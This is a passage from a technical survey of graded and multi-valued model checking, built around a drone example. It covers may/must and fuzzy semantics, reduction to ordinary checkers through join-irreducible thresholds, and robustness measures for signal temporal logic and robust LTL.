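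- In all other cases the verdict is unknown.

These are the three clauses of the may/must rule. The argument for EX is similar. Each transition contributes the meet of its weight and the value of φ at its target state. This meet is true only for a must transition to a state where φ is true, and it is false for every transition only if φ is false at every may successor. "Always" also agrees with the rule, because an algorithm computes it by applying AX repeatedly.

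Chechik and colleagues add a condition to their definition of "until" on all paths, and so to AF ("eventually" on all paths), for states that have no certain way out. Suppose a state's only transition is doubtful and leads back to itself, and the goal is false there. Without the condition, AF goal would be unknown, because the transition might not exist. The condition requires that some next state also satisfies the formula, which makes the verdict false. It can also make the verdict more cautious than under the may/must rule. If the only exit is doubtful and leads straight to the goal, every may path reaches the goal, so the may/must verdict is true, but Chechik and colleagues' definition gives unknown.

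Graded methods that use the implication rule discount a weak path, as three-valued methods do, because both follow the same formula. Turning a must transition to an unsafe state into a may transition raises the three-valued verdict from false to unknown, and lowering the weight of the gust from 1 to 0.3 raises the implication rule's verdict from 0.2 to 0.7. Only the meet rule marks a property down for a weak path, and it does so with three values too. Under that rule, a doubtful transition to a safe state gives unknown, although the property holds with or without the transition.

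The table also shows that the residuum and meet rules don't suit missing information, because filling a gap in the model can reverse a definite verdict. If n is plainly unsafe and the gust is in doubt, both rules make AX safe false, but the verdict becomes "true" if an engineer then rules out the gust. The residuum rule can also flip the other way. If the gust and the clearance at n are both unknown, it gives "true", which becomes "false" if the gust turns out to be real and the clearance too small. Only the implication column preserves definite verdicts under refinement.

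### The same result from two cutoffs

Jamroga and colleagues reach the may/must rule differently, using two cutoffs. The lower cutoff designates both "true" and "unknown", which keeps every may transition, while the higher one designates only "true", which keeps just the must transitions. AX φ is true if it is true with the lower cutoff, false if it is false with the higher one, and otherwise unknown. For the drone, AX safe is again unknown.

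Their lemma covers a single AX in front of a formula that contains no other AX, and assumes that the may transitions form a function. The implication rule needs no such restriction, because it assigns every subformula a three-valued verdict before the next operator uses that verdict.

By contrast, a single cutoff on a three-valued scale either keeps every doubtful transition or drops them all, so the modeller is back to guessing whether to draw the arrow. A finer scale makes the guess better informed, but it is still a guess. If the gust's weight falls below the cutoff, the gust has no effect on the verdict.

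### Weights are not probabilities

Weights and probabilities match for a single step but differ when the drone keeps flying. In one step, a weight of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance, and the implication rule's 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of staying safe.

The value of "always safe" comes from the same rounds of recalculation as in the three-valued case, starting from 1 everywhere.

| Round | h | c | n |
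|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The fourth and later rounds change nothing, so "always safe" has the value 0.7 at h however long the flight lasts. Suppose instead that a gust hits the drone with probability 0.3 each time it leaves its hover, independently of the other times.

| Departures from the hover | Implication rule | Probability of no gust so far |
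|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.7 | about 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.7 | about 0.03 |

After ten departures the drone has almost certainly been near the wall, and over an endless flight the probability that it always stays safe is 0.

The constant makes sense, however, if the 0.3 expresses doubt about one lasting fact, such as whether the ventilation shaft can produce a strong gust. Flying past it ten times doesn't create ten separate doubts. Even a probability can behave this way. If 30% of such buildings have a dangerous shaft and the rest have a harmless one, the chance of a safe flight never falls below 0.7, however many times the drone passes. But the implication rule can't add up different doubts. If the drone passes ten unrelated shafts, each with weight 0.3, the result is still 0.7, because the rule uses only the largest single doubt.

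The weights on the transitions out of a state also don't have to add up to 1, as probabilities do. If the drone had a 0.3 probability of going to n, it would have a 0.7 probability of going to c, but the weight for n can be 0.3 while the weight for c is 1. If the engineer splits n into five positions along the wall, each of the five transitions can keep the weight 0.3, whereas a probability of 0.3 would have to be divided among them.

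Jamroga and colleagues still borrow from probability and suggest reading weights as a qualitative distribution over the next states, which covers every possible outcome without assigning numbers that sum to 1. This reading leads them to require that AX φ have the value x whenever φ has the value x at every successor.

### Possibilistic and fuzzy versions

Possibility theory gives the implication rule a clearer meaning. In its graded form, each situation has a degree of possibility, and at least one situation must have degree 1. The possibility Π(φ) is the highest degree of any situation where φ holds, and the necessity N(φ) is 1 − Π(¬φ). If n is plainly unsafe and the weights are degrees of possibility, then "unsafe in the next state" has possibility 0.3 and "safe in the next state" has necessity 0.7, which is the value the implication rule gives.

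The same idea extends to whole runs if a run is as possible as its least possible transition. A run that goes through n has possibility 0.3 whether it does so once or ten times, so "always safe" has necessity 0.7 on a flight of any length. Requiring one fully possible situation means that every state must have an outgoing transition of weight 1, which is the same condition that repaired the implication and residuum rules.

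Fuzzy logic allows more freedom in how values combine. Chechik and colleagues note that their sets of states become ordinary fuzzy sets when the lattice is the interval from 0 to 1. Hansen and Poiger (2025), in *Many-Valued Coalgebraic Dynamic Logics*, state the residuum rule in a general form. They replace the meet in the rule for EX with an operation ⊙, a kind of "and" that need not take the lower value, and they require the matching "if ... then" to satisfy

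$$a \odot b \le c \quad\text{exactly when}\quad a \le (b \to c).$$

Fitting's rule is the case where ⊙ is the meet. Three standard choices give different verdicts on AX safe at h.

| Logic | a ⊙ b | a → b | Gust 0.3 | Gust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the lower of a and b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.2 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
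| product | a × b | b / a, but at most 1 | about 0.67 | 1 |

All three versions give 1 when the weight is no higher than the value of φ, so a gust of weight 0.1 does not lower the result. The Łukasiewicz version subtracts from 1 only the amount by which the weight exceeds the value of φ. It avoids the Gödel version's jump and keeps AX and EX dual. With three values, it differs from the may/must rule only when the transition and φ are both unknown. It then gives "true", which further information could overturn.

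In the product version, weights multiply along a path, as independent probabilities do. Two transitions of weight 0.7 in a row give "the drone can get there in two steps" a value of 0.49. The weights are still not probabilities, because EX takes the best path instead of adding the paths together. A second route of the same quality therefore leaves the value at 0.49.

In less regular lattices, going from single steps to whole runs can give different results depending on how the temporal operators are defined. *Model checking computation tree logic over finite lattices* compares definitions based on paths, fixed points and algebra, and shows that the three coincide only if the lattice meets a certain condition.

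### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work studies the logic itself and ways to compare or shrink weighted models. Hansen and Poiger prove strong completeness for several logics with weighted transitions, meaning that a fixed set of axioms yields everything that follows from any set of assumptions. Their logics describe programs and express "always" through a program that repeats a step any number of times. The completeness results exclude repetition, so they cover "safe after the next three steps" but not "always safe".

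When two engineers build weighted models of the same drone, the models rarely agree exactly. In *Hennessy-Milner Type Theorems for Fuzzy Multimodal Logics Over Heyting Algebras*, Stanković, Ćirić and Ignjatović (2025) study fuzzy bisimulations, which relate the states of two models by degree rather than as simply equivalent or different. They also introduce a weaker kind of bisimulation that depends on a chosen set of formulas, so engineers can focus a comparison on the properties that matter to them.

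In *On Generalized Performance Evaluation and Generalized Controller Synthesis*, Cao (2026) evaluates systems over a complete lattice with an additional operation for combining values. Model checking is a special case of this evaluation. Cao gives an algorithm for when the lattice and the set of processes are both finite.

Das, Ray and Mali (2026), in *A Bitopological Approach to Finite Reduction and Bounded Exact-Value Certificates*, return to Fitting's logic with graded statements but yes-or-no transitions. They merge states that no formula over a chosen vocabulary can distinguish, which preserves the exact value of every formula over that vocabulary. They also construct small counterexamples that preserve the exact value with which a formula fails.

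A counterexample may need more than one successor of a state. In the two-source diamond, AX safe is "false" if only the rangefinder confirms safety in one next state and only the camera does in another, but it takes both states to show this. Das and colleagues show that the number of successors needed at each state depends only on the height of the lattice and the number of "every next state" subformulas. For AX safe in the diamond, the limit is two, even if the full model has thousands of states.

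## Computing a graded verdict with an ordinary model checker

Bruns and Godefroid showed that an engineer can compute the exact degree of truth with an ordinary model checker by running a few yes-or-no checks, each with a different standard for what counts as true. Three-valued checking, with its pessimistic and optimistic runs, is the smallest case of this method.

### One check per threshold

Suppose the drone's clearance has four grades, from lowest to highest: none, poor, fair and good. Clearance is good at h, fair at c and poor at n. The gust is, for now, an ordinary transition that certainly exists. The value of "always clear" at h is then poor, because that is the lowest grade on any run from h.

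To get a graded verdict from an ordinary checker, an engineer picks a grade as the threshold and labels a state "clear" if its clearance reaches that grade. The checker then returns yes or no. The engineer repeats this for each grade above "none" and takes the join of the thresholds that returned yes, which in a chain is the highest of them.

| Property at h | Threshold poor | Threshold fair | Threshold good | Verdict |
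|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG clear | passes | fails | fails | poor |
| AG EF clear | passes | passes | passes | good |
| EF ¬clear | passes | passes | fails | fair |

"None" needs no check, because every value is at least "none". If no threshold passes, "none" is the verdict.

In the last row, "not" reverses the chain, so "not clear" has the grade none at h, poor at c and fair at n. The engineer has to work out these grades before applying the threshold. With the threshold at poor, n therefore gets both labels, "clear" and "not clear". If the checker instead negated the thresholded "clear" label, EF ¬clear would fail at poor and pass at fair and good, and the verdict would wrongly be "good". Using separate labels for negated basic statements, as in the three-valued method, avoids this error.

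### Join-irreducible values

A chain needs a threshold for every value above the lowest, but other lattices may need fewer, because only the join-irreducible values are needed as thresholds. A value ℓ is join-irreducible if it isn't the lowest value and isn't the join of two other values (ℓ = x ∨ y only if ℓ = x or ℓ = y). In a diagram of a finite lattice, these are the values with exactly one line leading down from them.

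In the two-source diamond, a ("true according to the rangefinder") and b ("true according to the camera") are join-irreducible, but "true" is not, because it is the join of a and b. The diamond therefore needs two checks, one on the model according to the rangefinder and one on the model according to the camera. An example is the earlier case without the gust, where only the rangefinder indicates that the corridor is safe and only the camera indicates that the hovering position is safe.

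| Property at h | Rangefinder's model | Camera's model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG safe | fails at h | fails at c | false |
| EF safe | passes | passes | true |
| AX safe | passes | fails | a |

The idea goes back to Fitting's panel of experts. In a longer version of their paper, Bruns and Godefroid call the join-irreducible values experts, each of whom accepts a statement if the statement's value is at least the expert's own. Fitting worked with modal logic and one particular kind of negation, and Bruns and Godefroid extended the construction to the mu-calculus and other kinds of negation. *Multi-Valued Model Checking via Classical Model Checking* gives an equally general reduction, which Bruns and Godefroid say was discovered independently.

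The method is correct because of two facts. The first is Birkhoff's representation theorem, which implies that every value in a finite distributive lattice is the join of the join-irreducible values at or below it. A lattice is distributive if "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) satisfy x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z).

The other fact is that a threshold gives the same result whether the engineer applies it to the labels before the check or to the verdict afterwards. For "and" this is true in any lattice, since x ∧ y is at least ℓ exactly when both x and y are. For "or", suppose that ℓ is join-irreducible and x ∨ y is at least ℓ. Then

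$$\ell = \ell \wedge (x \vee y) = (\ell \wedge x) \vee (\ell \wedge y).$$

Since ℓ can't be the join of two other values, it equals ℓ ∧ x or ℓ ∧ y, so x or y is at least ℓ. Temporal operators and path quantifiers are only longer meets and joins, so the same holds for a whole formula. Writing M_ℓ for the yes-or-no model with threshold ℓ, the verdict is

$$[\varphi] = \bigvee \{\ell \text{ join-irreducible} : M_\ell \text{ satisfies } \varphi\}.$$

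### Why the lattice has to be distributive

Chechik and colleagues describe a five-valued lattice for two sources, A and B, that may disagree or both lack information. "True" is at the top and "false" at the bottom. Between them are "true for A only", "true for B only" and "unknown", none of which ranks above another. The lattice isn't distributive, although it looks reasonable.

Suppose "the battery is charged" is unknown, "the corridor is safe" is true for A only, and "the hovering position is safe" is true for B only. The claim is that the battery is charged and at least one of the two places is safe. The join of the two safety values is "true", so the claim's correct value is the meet of "true" and "unknown", which is "unknown".

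All three middle values are join-irreducible, so the method runs three checks. With the threshold at "unknown", the battery statement counts as true, but both safety statements count as false, so the check fails. With the threshold at either of the other two values, the battery statement counts as false, and the check fails again. The method therefore returns "false" instead of "unknown". Every value in this lattice is still a join of join-irreducible values, but the rule for "or" fails because the join of two values can reach the threshold even when neither value does.

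A modeller can usually avoid the problem by choosing a different lattice. If each of two sources gives true, unknown or false, the nine possible pairs of answers form a distributive lattice with four join-irreducible values. In a 2016 version of their work, Jamroga and colleagues use a distributive lattice of six values, with "inconsistent" and "undecided" side by side in the middle, one value just above them and one just below. Both lattices need four checks.

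One example models two autonomous vehicles at an intersection. It keeps the model small by merging all the states in which at least one vehicle is outside the intersection and no collision has happened. "Vehicle 1 is inside" is true in some of the merged states and false in others, so its value is "inconsistent", and so is the value of vehicle 1's ability to enter. The penalty after a collision depends on a long calculation that the program did not finish in time, so the vehicles' joint ability to get vehicle 1 penalised is "undecided". An engineer would repair the inconsistent values by splitting the merged state, and the undecided one by letting the calculation finish.

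### How many checks it takes

Computing a graded verdict takes at most one ordinary check for each join-irreducible truth value, and there can be far fewer of these than truth values overall. Ten independent experts give 1,024 truth values but only ten join-irreducible ones, one for each expert.

On a chain, binary search needs even fewer checks. The engineer checks the middle threshold first, then the middle of the upper half if it passes or of the lower half if it fails, and so on. A scale with 100 grades needs at most seven checks this way. In other lattices, a pass at one threshold still guarantees a pass at every lower one, so the engineer can start with the highest thresholds and skip any below one that has passed.

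Only the values that occur in the model matter, together with their meets and joins, so the method also works for the infinitely many values between 0 and 1, of which a finite model uses only finitely many. The pollution lattice has six join-irreducible values, and Jamroga and colleagues work through all six on their small map with two drones and four locations. They check whether the drones can visit every location, finish at the target and have at least one of them register pollution there. The check fails at "true" and "true by ground" and passes at the other four thresholds, so the verdict is "true by drone". The sensors on this map produce only four different values, which form a chain, and only three of the six yes-or-no models are distinct, so binary search would have needed two checks.

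Bruns and Godefroid use the implication rule for weighted transitions, so AX and EX need different sets of transitions, as they do with may and must lists. At threshold v on a numerical scale, EX uses the transitions with weight at least v, and AX uses those with weight greater than 1 − v. Bruns and Godefroid fit both sets into one ordinary graph by making two copies of every state, one for the transitions EX uses and one for those AX uses.

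### Checking all thresholds together

Separate runs can repeat a lot of work, since the models for neighbouring thresholds are often nearly the same. Chechik and colleagues built a model checker that handles all the thresholds in a single run. The checker is symbolic, meaning it works with sets of states, stored as compact diagrams, instead of visiting states one at a time.

In a graded model, a state belongs to the set of "states where the drone is clear" to some degree. The checker represents this graded set with ordinary sets called cuts, one for each join-irreducible value. The cut for a value contains the states whose degree of membership is at least that value.

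| Cut | clear | not clear |
|---|---|---|
| at least poor | h, c, n | c, n |
| at least fair | h, c | n |
| good | h | none |

For "and", the checker intersects the two cuts at each value, and for "or" it takes their union. For "not", it takes the states outside another cut of the same statement, which it looks up in a table computed in advance. For example, the states where "not clear" is at least poor are those outside the "good" cut of "clear". For EX, the checker takes the predecessors of each cut, and for "until" it repeats these operations until nothing changes. The final cuts give the formula's value at every state.

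An earlier version of their checker kept a set for every truth value, so computing an "and" could take one set operation for each pair of values. For the nine-valued lattice of two sources, that is up to 81 operations, while using the cuts takes four.

Another earlier version kept each graded set in one large diagram. Chechik and colleagues compared this with storing a separate diagram for each of the four cuts, using random functions over the nine-valued lattice. With six variables, the single diagram had an average size of 66,434 and each cut averaged 7,510, so the four cuts together took less than half the space. With three variables, the averages were 99 and 66, so the four cuts together were larger than the single diagram. Real models with more regular structure could behave differently from random functions.

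The choice between separate runs and a direct method is mostly practical. With separate runs, an engineer can use an existing checker and benefit from any improvements to it. A direct method can avoid unnecessary work. For example, if the formula is a single basic statement and the lattice has ten independent experts, a direct checker reads one label, while the reduction may need ten checks. The cuts also require a distributive lattice, so for other lattices the tool of Chechik and colleagues switches back to the single large diagram. Bruns and Godefroid also designed a direct method, based on automata, that doesn't have this requirement.

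Specialised tools also need maintenance. The *xchek user manual* calls XChek a "best-effort" implementation, recommends restarting it before loading a new model and warns that it sometimes runs out of memory while computing a counterexample. But a direct tool need not be slow. In *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik report from preliminary experience that their software model checker YASM builds and analyses models with Belnap's four values without much overhead compared with its yes-or-no counterpart.

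### Comparing two degrees inside a formula

Thresholds do not work when a formula compares two degrees of truth using the arrow operator of Jamroga and colleagues. The formula φ₁ → φ₂ is true if φ₂ is at least as true as φ₁, and false otherwise. Such comparisons are common in requirements, for example that a drone should be able to do its job at least as well as conditions allow.

With the four grades of clearance, AG (clear → EX clear) means that wherever the drone is, it can move to a state where its clearance is at least as good. This is false when the gust is included, because the clearance is good in the hover and worse in both states the drone can reach from there.

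With the threshold at poor, every state counts as clear, so the check passes. It also passes at fair, because every state has a successor with at least fair clearance. It fails only at good. The join of the passing thresholds is "fair", which isn't a possible value for a formula that can only be true or false. The checks at the low thresholds miss the drop from good to fair because both grades count as clear there.

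A translation to more than two values still fails if it merges two different values, x and y. They can't each be at least as high as the other, so assume that x is not at least as high as y. In a state where one statement has the value y and another has the value x, the comparison "y-statement → x-statement" is false in the original model. After the merger, both statements have the same value, so the comparison is true. Jamroga and colleagues conclude that a translation that is correct for all comparisons must keep every value distinct, so no smaller set of values is enough.

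This rules out any translation that fixes in advance, for all models and formulas, which values to merge. It doesn't rule out using an ordinary checker. The algorithm that Jamroga and colleagues propose works from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. Choose a comparison whose two sides contain no further comparisons.
2. Compute the value of each side at every state with the threshold method.
3. Compare the two values at each state, and store the result as a new true-or-false label.
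4. Put the new label in the formula in place of the comparison, and repeat until no comparisons remain.

For the drone, one round is enough.

| | h | c | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | good | fair | poor |
| EX clear | fair | good | good |
| clear → EX clear | false | true | true |

The new label is false at h, so "always" fails there and the verdict is "false", as it should be.

The disadvantage is that step 2 requires a value at every state, whereas a formula without comparisons may require one only at the starting state. The number of ordinary checks still grows only linearly with the length of the formula and the number of truth values, so the problem stays in the same complexity class as its yes-or-no version.

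### Drones looking for pollution

Jamroga and colleagues tested the algorithm on a larger version of their Cracow example. One, two or three drones start at location 0 of a map and can fly along each connection in both directions. At each step, a drone flies north, south, east or west, or waits. Flying uses energy, and a drone with an empty battery stays where it is but can still broadcast its readings.

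Each drone measures pollution at its own location and receives readings by Bluetooth from drones at the same or neighbouring locations. A monitoring centre broadcasts the readings of all the ground sensors. "Polluted" again takes its values from the pollution lattice.

The first property compares the highest degree of pollution that a drone might detect on some run with the highest degree that it has a strategy to guarantee. The guaranteed degree is hard to compute exactly because a drone doesn't know the full state of the system and has to make the same choice in situations it can't tell apart. The program therefore computed a lower and an upper estimate, which determine the answer if they agree. They agreed in every case that finished.

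The table gives results for the right side, with the time for the lower estimate. "Nearly true" means the join of "true by drone" and "true by ground", which is just below "true".

| Drones | Energy | States | Time to check | Detection the drone can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.03 s | true by ground |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 0.05 s | nearly true |
| 1 | 4 | 61 | 0.22 s | true |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,798,740 | 6,126 s | true |
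| 1 | 12,000 | 2,158,740 | over 2 hours | – |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | 0.66 s | nearly true |
| 2 | 10 | 55,757 | 323 s | true |
| 3 | 2 | 794 | 5.7 s | nearly true |
| 3 | 5 | 122,140 | 1,720 s | true |

Each run had a two-hour limit. With two drones and energy 100, or three drones and energy 10, the program couldn't even build the model in that time.

The verdict depends on the battery, not the number of drones, because the property concerns what one drone can do for itself. The property is only partly true up to energy 3 and true from energy 4, presumably because the nearest place where both sensors register pollution is four moves away. Jamroga and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no check would have returned "false" for the small batteries. That assumes only "true" counts as detection. An engineer who accepted the ground sensor's reading alone would have got "true" even at energy 1. The graded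 verdict covers both standards, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one beforehand.

A verdict of "nearly true" means that the check passes at the threshold "true by drone" and also at "true by ground", but the two passes may rely on different strategies. The drone might have to fly one route to find pollution with its own sensor and another to reach a place where the ground sensor registers it. An engineer who needs one route that does both has to state that as a separate property. When the truth values form a chain, the join is the value of the best strategy, so a single strategy achieves the verdict.

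Both sides of the comparison had the same value in every configuration where both checks finished, so the comparison is true in all of them. This is not very surprising, because the readings at a location never change and the drone controls its own moves. If the drone might find pollution somewhere, it can choose to go there.

A second experiment tested whether at least one of three cooperating drones could detect pollution at location 7. The verdict was "true by ground" at every energy level from 2 to 7. Larger batteries made no difference, because the readings there stay the same however often the drones visit. At energy 7, the model had 880,562 states, and computing the lower estimate took 6,383 seconds. At energy 8, it had 1,850,861 states, and the check timed out.

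Jamroga and colleagues report that running times scale much as they do in yes-or-no checking. They base this on results from an earlier paper and did not compare the two kinds of check side by side, but similar scaling is expected in theory because the pollution lattice needs at most six ordinary checks for each side of the comparison. The main obstacle is the number of states, which at energy 5 grows from 106 for one drone to 3,288 for two and 122,140 for three. A bigger battery also adds states, about 180 per unit of energy for a single drone, even after the drone can reach everything worth finding. The largest one-drone models are best seen as a stress test, because Jamroga and colleagues assume missions of at most 30 minutes, and a drone that made 10,000 moves in that time would have less than a fifth of a second for each.

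The study doesn't test how well the verdicts predict real flights. Jamroga and colleagues designed the map as a benchmark and used no flight data. They justify keeping the readings fixed on the grounds that missions are short, but a cloud of pollution can drift in half an hour. If it does, a drone following the strategy behind a verdict of "true" may find clean air when it arrives.

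## Grading single runs, finished and unfinished

Engineers can also grade a recorded or simulated flight directly, without building a Kripke structure. Most graded verification in robotics works this way, because position, speed and clearance vary continuously and don't fit easily into a finite graph. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, note that model checking such systems is in most cases undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give a correct answer for every input. Engineers therefore rely heavily on tests, and they learn more from a graded result than from a pass or fail.

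### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Robotics engineers often write properties in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. Its basic statements compare a changing quantity, called a signal, with a threshold, as in "the clearance is at least 2 m". Its temporal operators can have a time window, so F with the window [0, 30] means "at some point in the next 30 seconds".

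Robustness is a signed number that measures by what margin a run satisfies or violates a property. Tumova and colleagues credit the version for STL to Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler (2010). Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules compactly. With ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t,

$$\begin{aligned}
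\rho(v \ge c,\ t) &= v(t) - c \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\ t) &= \min(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\ t) &= \max(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{\tau \in [a,b]} \rho(\varphi, t+\tau) \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{\tau \in [a,b]} \rho(\varphi, t+\tau)
\end{aligned}$$

The real numbers form a chain, so their meet and join are min and max, and changing a number's sign is a De Morgan negation. Unlike with the four grades of clearance, the values of basic statements come directly from measurements.

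Suppose the drone must always keep at least 2 m of clearance, and its rangefinder takes four readings on each flight.

| | Readings (m) | Margins (m) | Robustness of "always at least 2 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Flight B | 5, 5, 1.9, 5 | 3, 3, −0.1, 3 | −0.1 |

"Until" combines min and max. For each moment, the rule takes the smaller of the goal's current margin and the other condition's lowest margin so far. The robustness is the largest of these results. Suppose flight A must stay 2 m clear of the walls until it is within 0.5 m of a charger, and its distances from the charger are 6, 4, 1 and 0.2 m. Only the fourth moment gives a positive result. At that moment the charger margin is 0.3 and the lowest clearance margin so far is 0.1, so the robustness is +0.1.

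*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, presents an algorithm that does this calculation in time that grows linearly with the length of the recording.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

A run satisfies the property if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If its robustness is zero, it may do either. For example, a reading of exactly 2 m satisfies "at least 2 m" and violates "more than 2 m", but the robustness is 0 in both cases.

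Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a run has robustness r, any other run that stays closer to it than |r| at every moment gets the same verdict. For clearance, if no reading changes by more than δ, then no margin does either. Taking the lowest or highest of several margins can't increase the largest change, and neither can reversing their signs. The robustness of the whole formula therefore changes by at most δ, so it can't change sign if δ is smaller than |r|. Flight A would still have obeyed the rule with every reading 9 cm lower, and flight B would still have broken it with every reading 9 cm higher.

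One simulation can therefore cover many flights. If wind and steering errors never push the drone more than 5 cm off a simulated path with robustness +0.1, all the resulting flights obey the rule. This works because moving the drone 5 cm changes its distance from the nearest wall by at most 5 cm. If an engineer wrote the same rule as "the square of the clearance is at least 4", Flight A would have robustness 0.41, but it couldn't tolerate a displacement of 41 cm. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states the general condition that each measured function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal.

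The recursive rules can understate how much disturbance a run tolerates. Suppose the drone must always be in range of beacon 1 or beacon 2. Along the corridor, beacon 1 covers positions from −1 m to 2 m, beacon 2 covers −2 m to 1 m, and the drone hovers at 0. The drone could drift almost 2 m either way and still be in range of a beacon, but it is only 1 m inside each beacon's range, so the robustness is 1. Kleene's tables lose information in the same way. Fainekos and Pappas give a property that cannot fail but still has robustness 0. They also show that the robustness is exact for satisfied properties that use only "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to basic statements, so Flight A's +0.1 is exact.

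Gaps between readings are more dangerous, because they can make the recorded robustness too high. If the drone's clearance can change by 1 m per second and the rangefinder takes one reading per second, the drone could have dropped to 1.75 m between readings of 2.1 m and 2.4 m. With ten readings per second, it could drop at most 5 cm below the lower of two neighbouring readings, so a recorded robustness of +0.1 would be enough to guarantee that the requirement also held between readings. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions of this kind for drawing conclusions about continuous motion from samples.

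### Only the worst instant counts

Flight B broke the rule by 10 cm at one reading and was 3 m inside the limit at the others. Its robustness is −0.1, the same as that of a flight that stayed at 1.9 m throughout. Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators*, describe the same effect in teams. If nine agents have robustness +10 and one has −0.01, the requirement that all ten satisfy the property gets −0.01. Similarly, if each drone must have at least three suitable neighbours, standard robustness can give the same value to a drone with exactly three and a drone with five, although the second could lose two and still meet the requirement.

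Grading a run by its worst instant is reasonable for a collision rule, since a single collision breaks the rule. It is less helpful when an engineer wants to compare two controllers that both break the rule, or to find out whether a change has improved one of them.

Another difficulty is that min and max compare numbers with different units. Suppose the drone must keep 2 m of clearance and also land with at least 60 seconds of battery time left. Flight A's smallest clearance is 2.1 m and it lands with 65 seconds left, so its margins are 0.1 m and 5 s, and its robustness is 0.1. If the engineer records clearance in centimetres, the margins become 10 and 5, and the robustness becomes 5. It is still positive, but it now comes from the battery margin instead of the clearance margin.

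The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a scale for its quantity. If the engineer regards 0.5 m and 20 s as comparable, the margins become 0.2 and 0.25. The result no longer depends on units, but it depends on the engineer's judgement that the two scales are comparable, and it no longer gives a tolerated displacement in metres. Smith and Leahy's planning problems don't have this difficulty, because every margin is a number of robots. A robustness of +1 means that there is at least one more robot than required wherever the task needs robots.

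### Averages and time margins

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) use averages so that the grade reflects more than the worst instant. A plain average of the margins would be a poor substitute for the minimum, because flight B, which broke the rule, would get a better grade (about 2.2) than flight A (about 0.53).

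A modified average can preserve the sign. For instance, if any margin is negative, it can count the positive ones as zero before averaging. Flight B then gets −0.025 and the flight that stayed at 1.9 m gets −0.1, which is a sensible ranking. But the size of a grade no longer guarantees that the flight could tolerate a disturbance that large. Flight A's grade is 0.53, yet a displacement of 11 cm at the wrong moment, rather than 53 cm, would be enough to break the rule. The grade also depends on the length of the flight, so Flight B's single breach would get −0.00025 in a flight with 400 readings.

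Planning algorithms often replace min and max with smooth approximations so that they can use gradients to improve a path in small steps. Smith and Leahy note that such methods are fast but can be unsound, so a positive number may no longer guarantee that the path satisfies the property.

Margins can also measure time. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits Donzé and Maler with an initial attempt to define robustness against timing errors. Suppose the drone must be in the corridor at step 5, and it is there from step 3 to step 9. It could run up to 2 steps late or 4 steps early and still satisfy the requirement, a tolerance that its margin in metres does not measure.

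When several things have to happen together, how far their timing can shift depends on whether they shift by the same amount. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) gives an example of two signals that can shift by 12 steps together, but only by 3 if they can shift separately. Similarly, if a drone and the automatic door it must fly through share a slow clock, both are delayed and the drone still gets through, but with separate clocks it may arrive at a closed door. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) uses the stricter version, in which each basic statement can shift by a different amount.

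Time margins don't measure distance. A drone that stays 1 cm inside its limit for an hour can have a large time margin, although a slight push would make it break the rule. The worst part of a task can also still determine the overall score. In an example from *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022), a run completes one subtask and fails another, and the failed subtask determines the time robustness of the whole task.

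Changing the property is sometimes simpler. If brief breaches are acceptable, an engineer can require that the drone spend no more than 2 seconds in total below 2 m. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends STL to such cumulative properties.

### Grading by how often a property fails

Robust linear temporal logic (rLTL) assigns degrees of truth without using measurements. Each basic statement is either true or false at any moment, and the degree depends on the pattern of these values over time (Tabuada and Neider, 2015, *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*). "Always safe" has five possible truth values.

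| How the run goes | Value |
|---|---|
| always safe | 1111 |
| unsafe only finitely often | 0111 |
| safe infinitely often and unsafe infinitely often | 0011 |
| safe only finitely often | 0001 |
| never safe | 0000 |

The four digits record whether the drone is always safe, safe from some point on, safe infinitely often, and safe at least once. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are degrees of falsity. Tabuada and Neider arrive at five values because formulas built from "always" and "eventually" can distinguish no breaches from some, and finitely many from infinitely many, but not three from four.

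In the drone's graph, "always safe" is false both for the run h, n, h, n, ... and for a run that goes to n once and then flies between h and c forever. rLTL gives the first run 0011 and the second 0111. If the ventilation switches off for good when the drone first leaves its hover, every run gets at least 0111.

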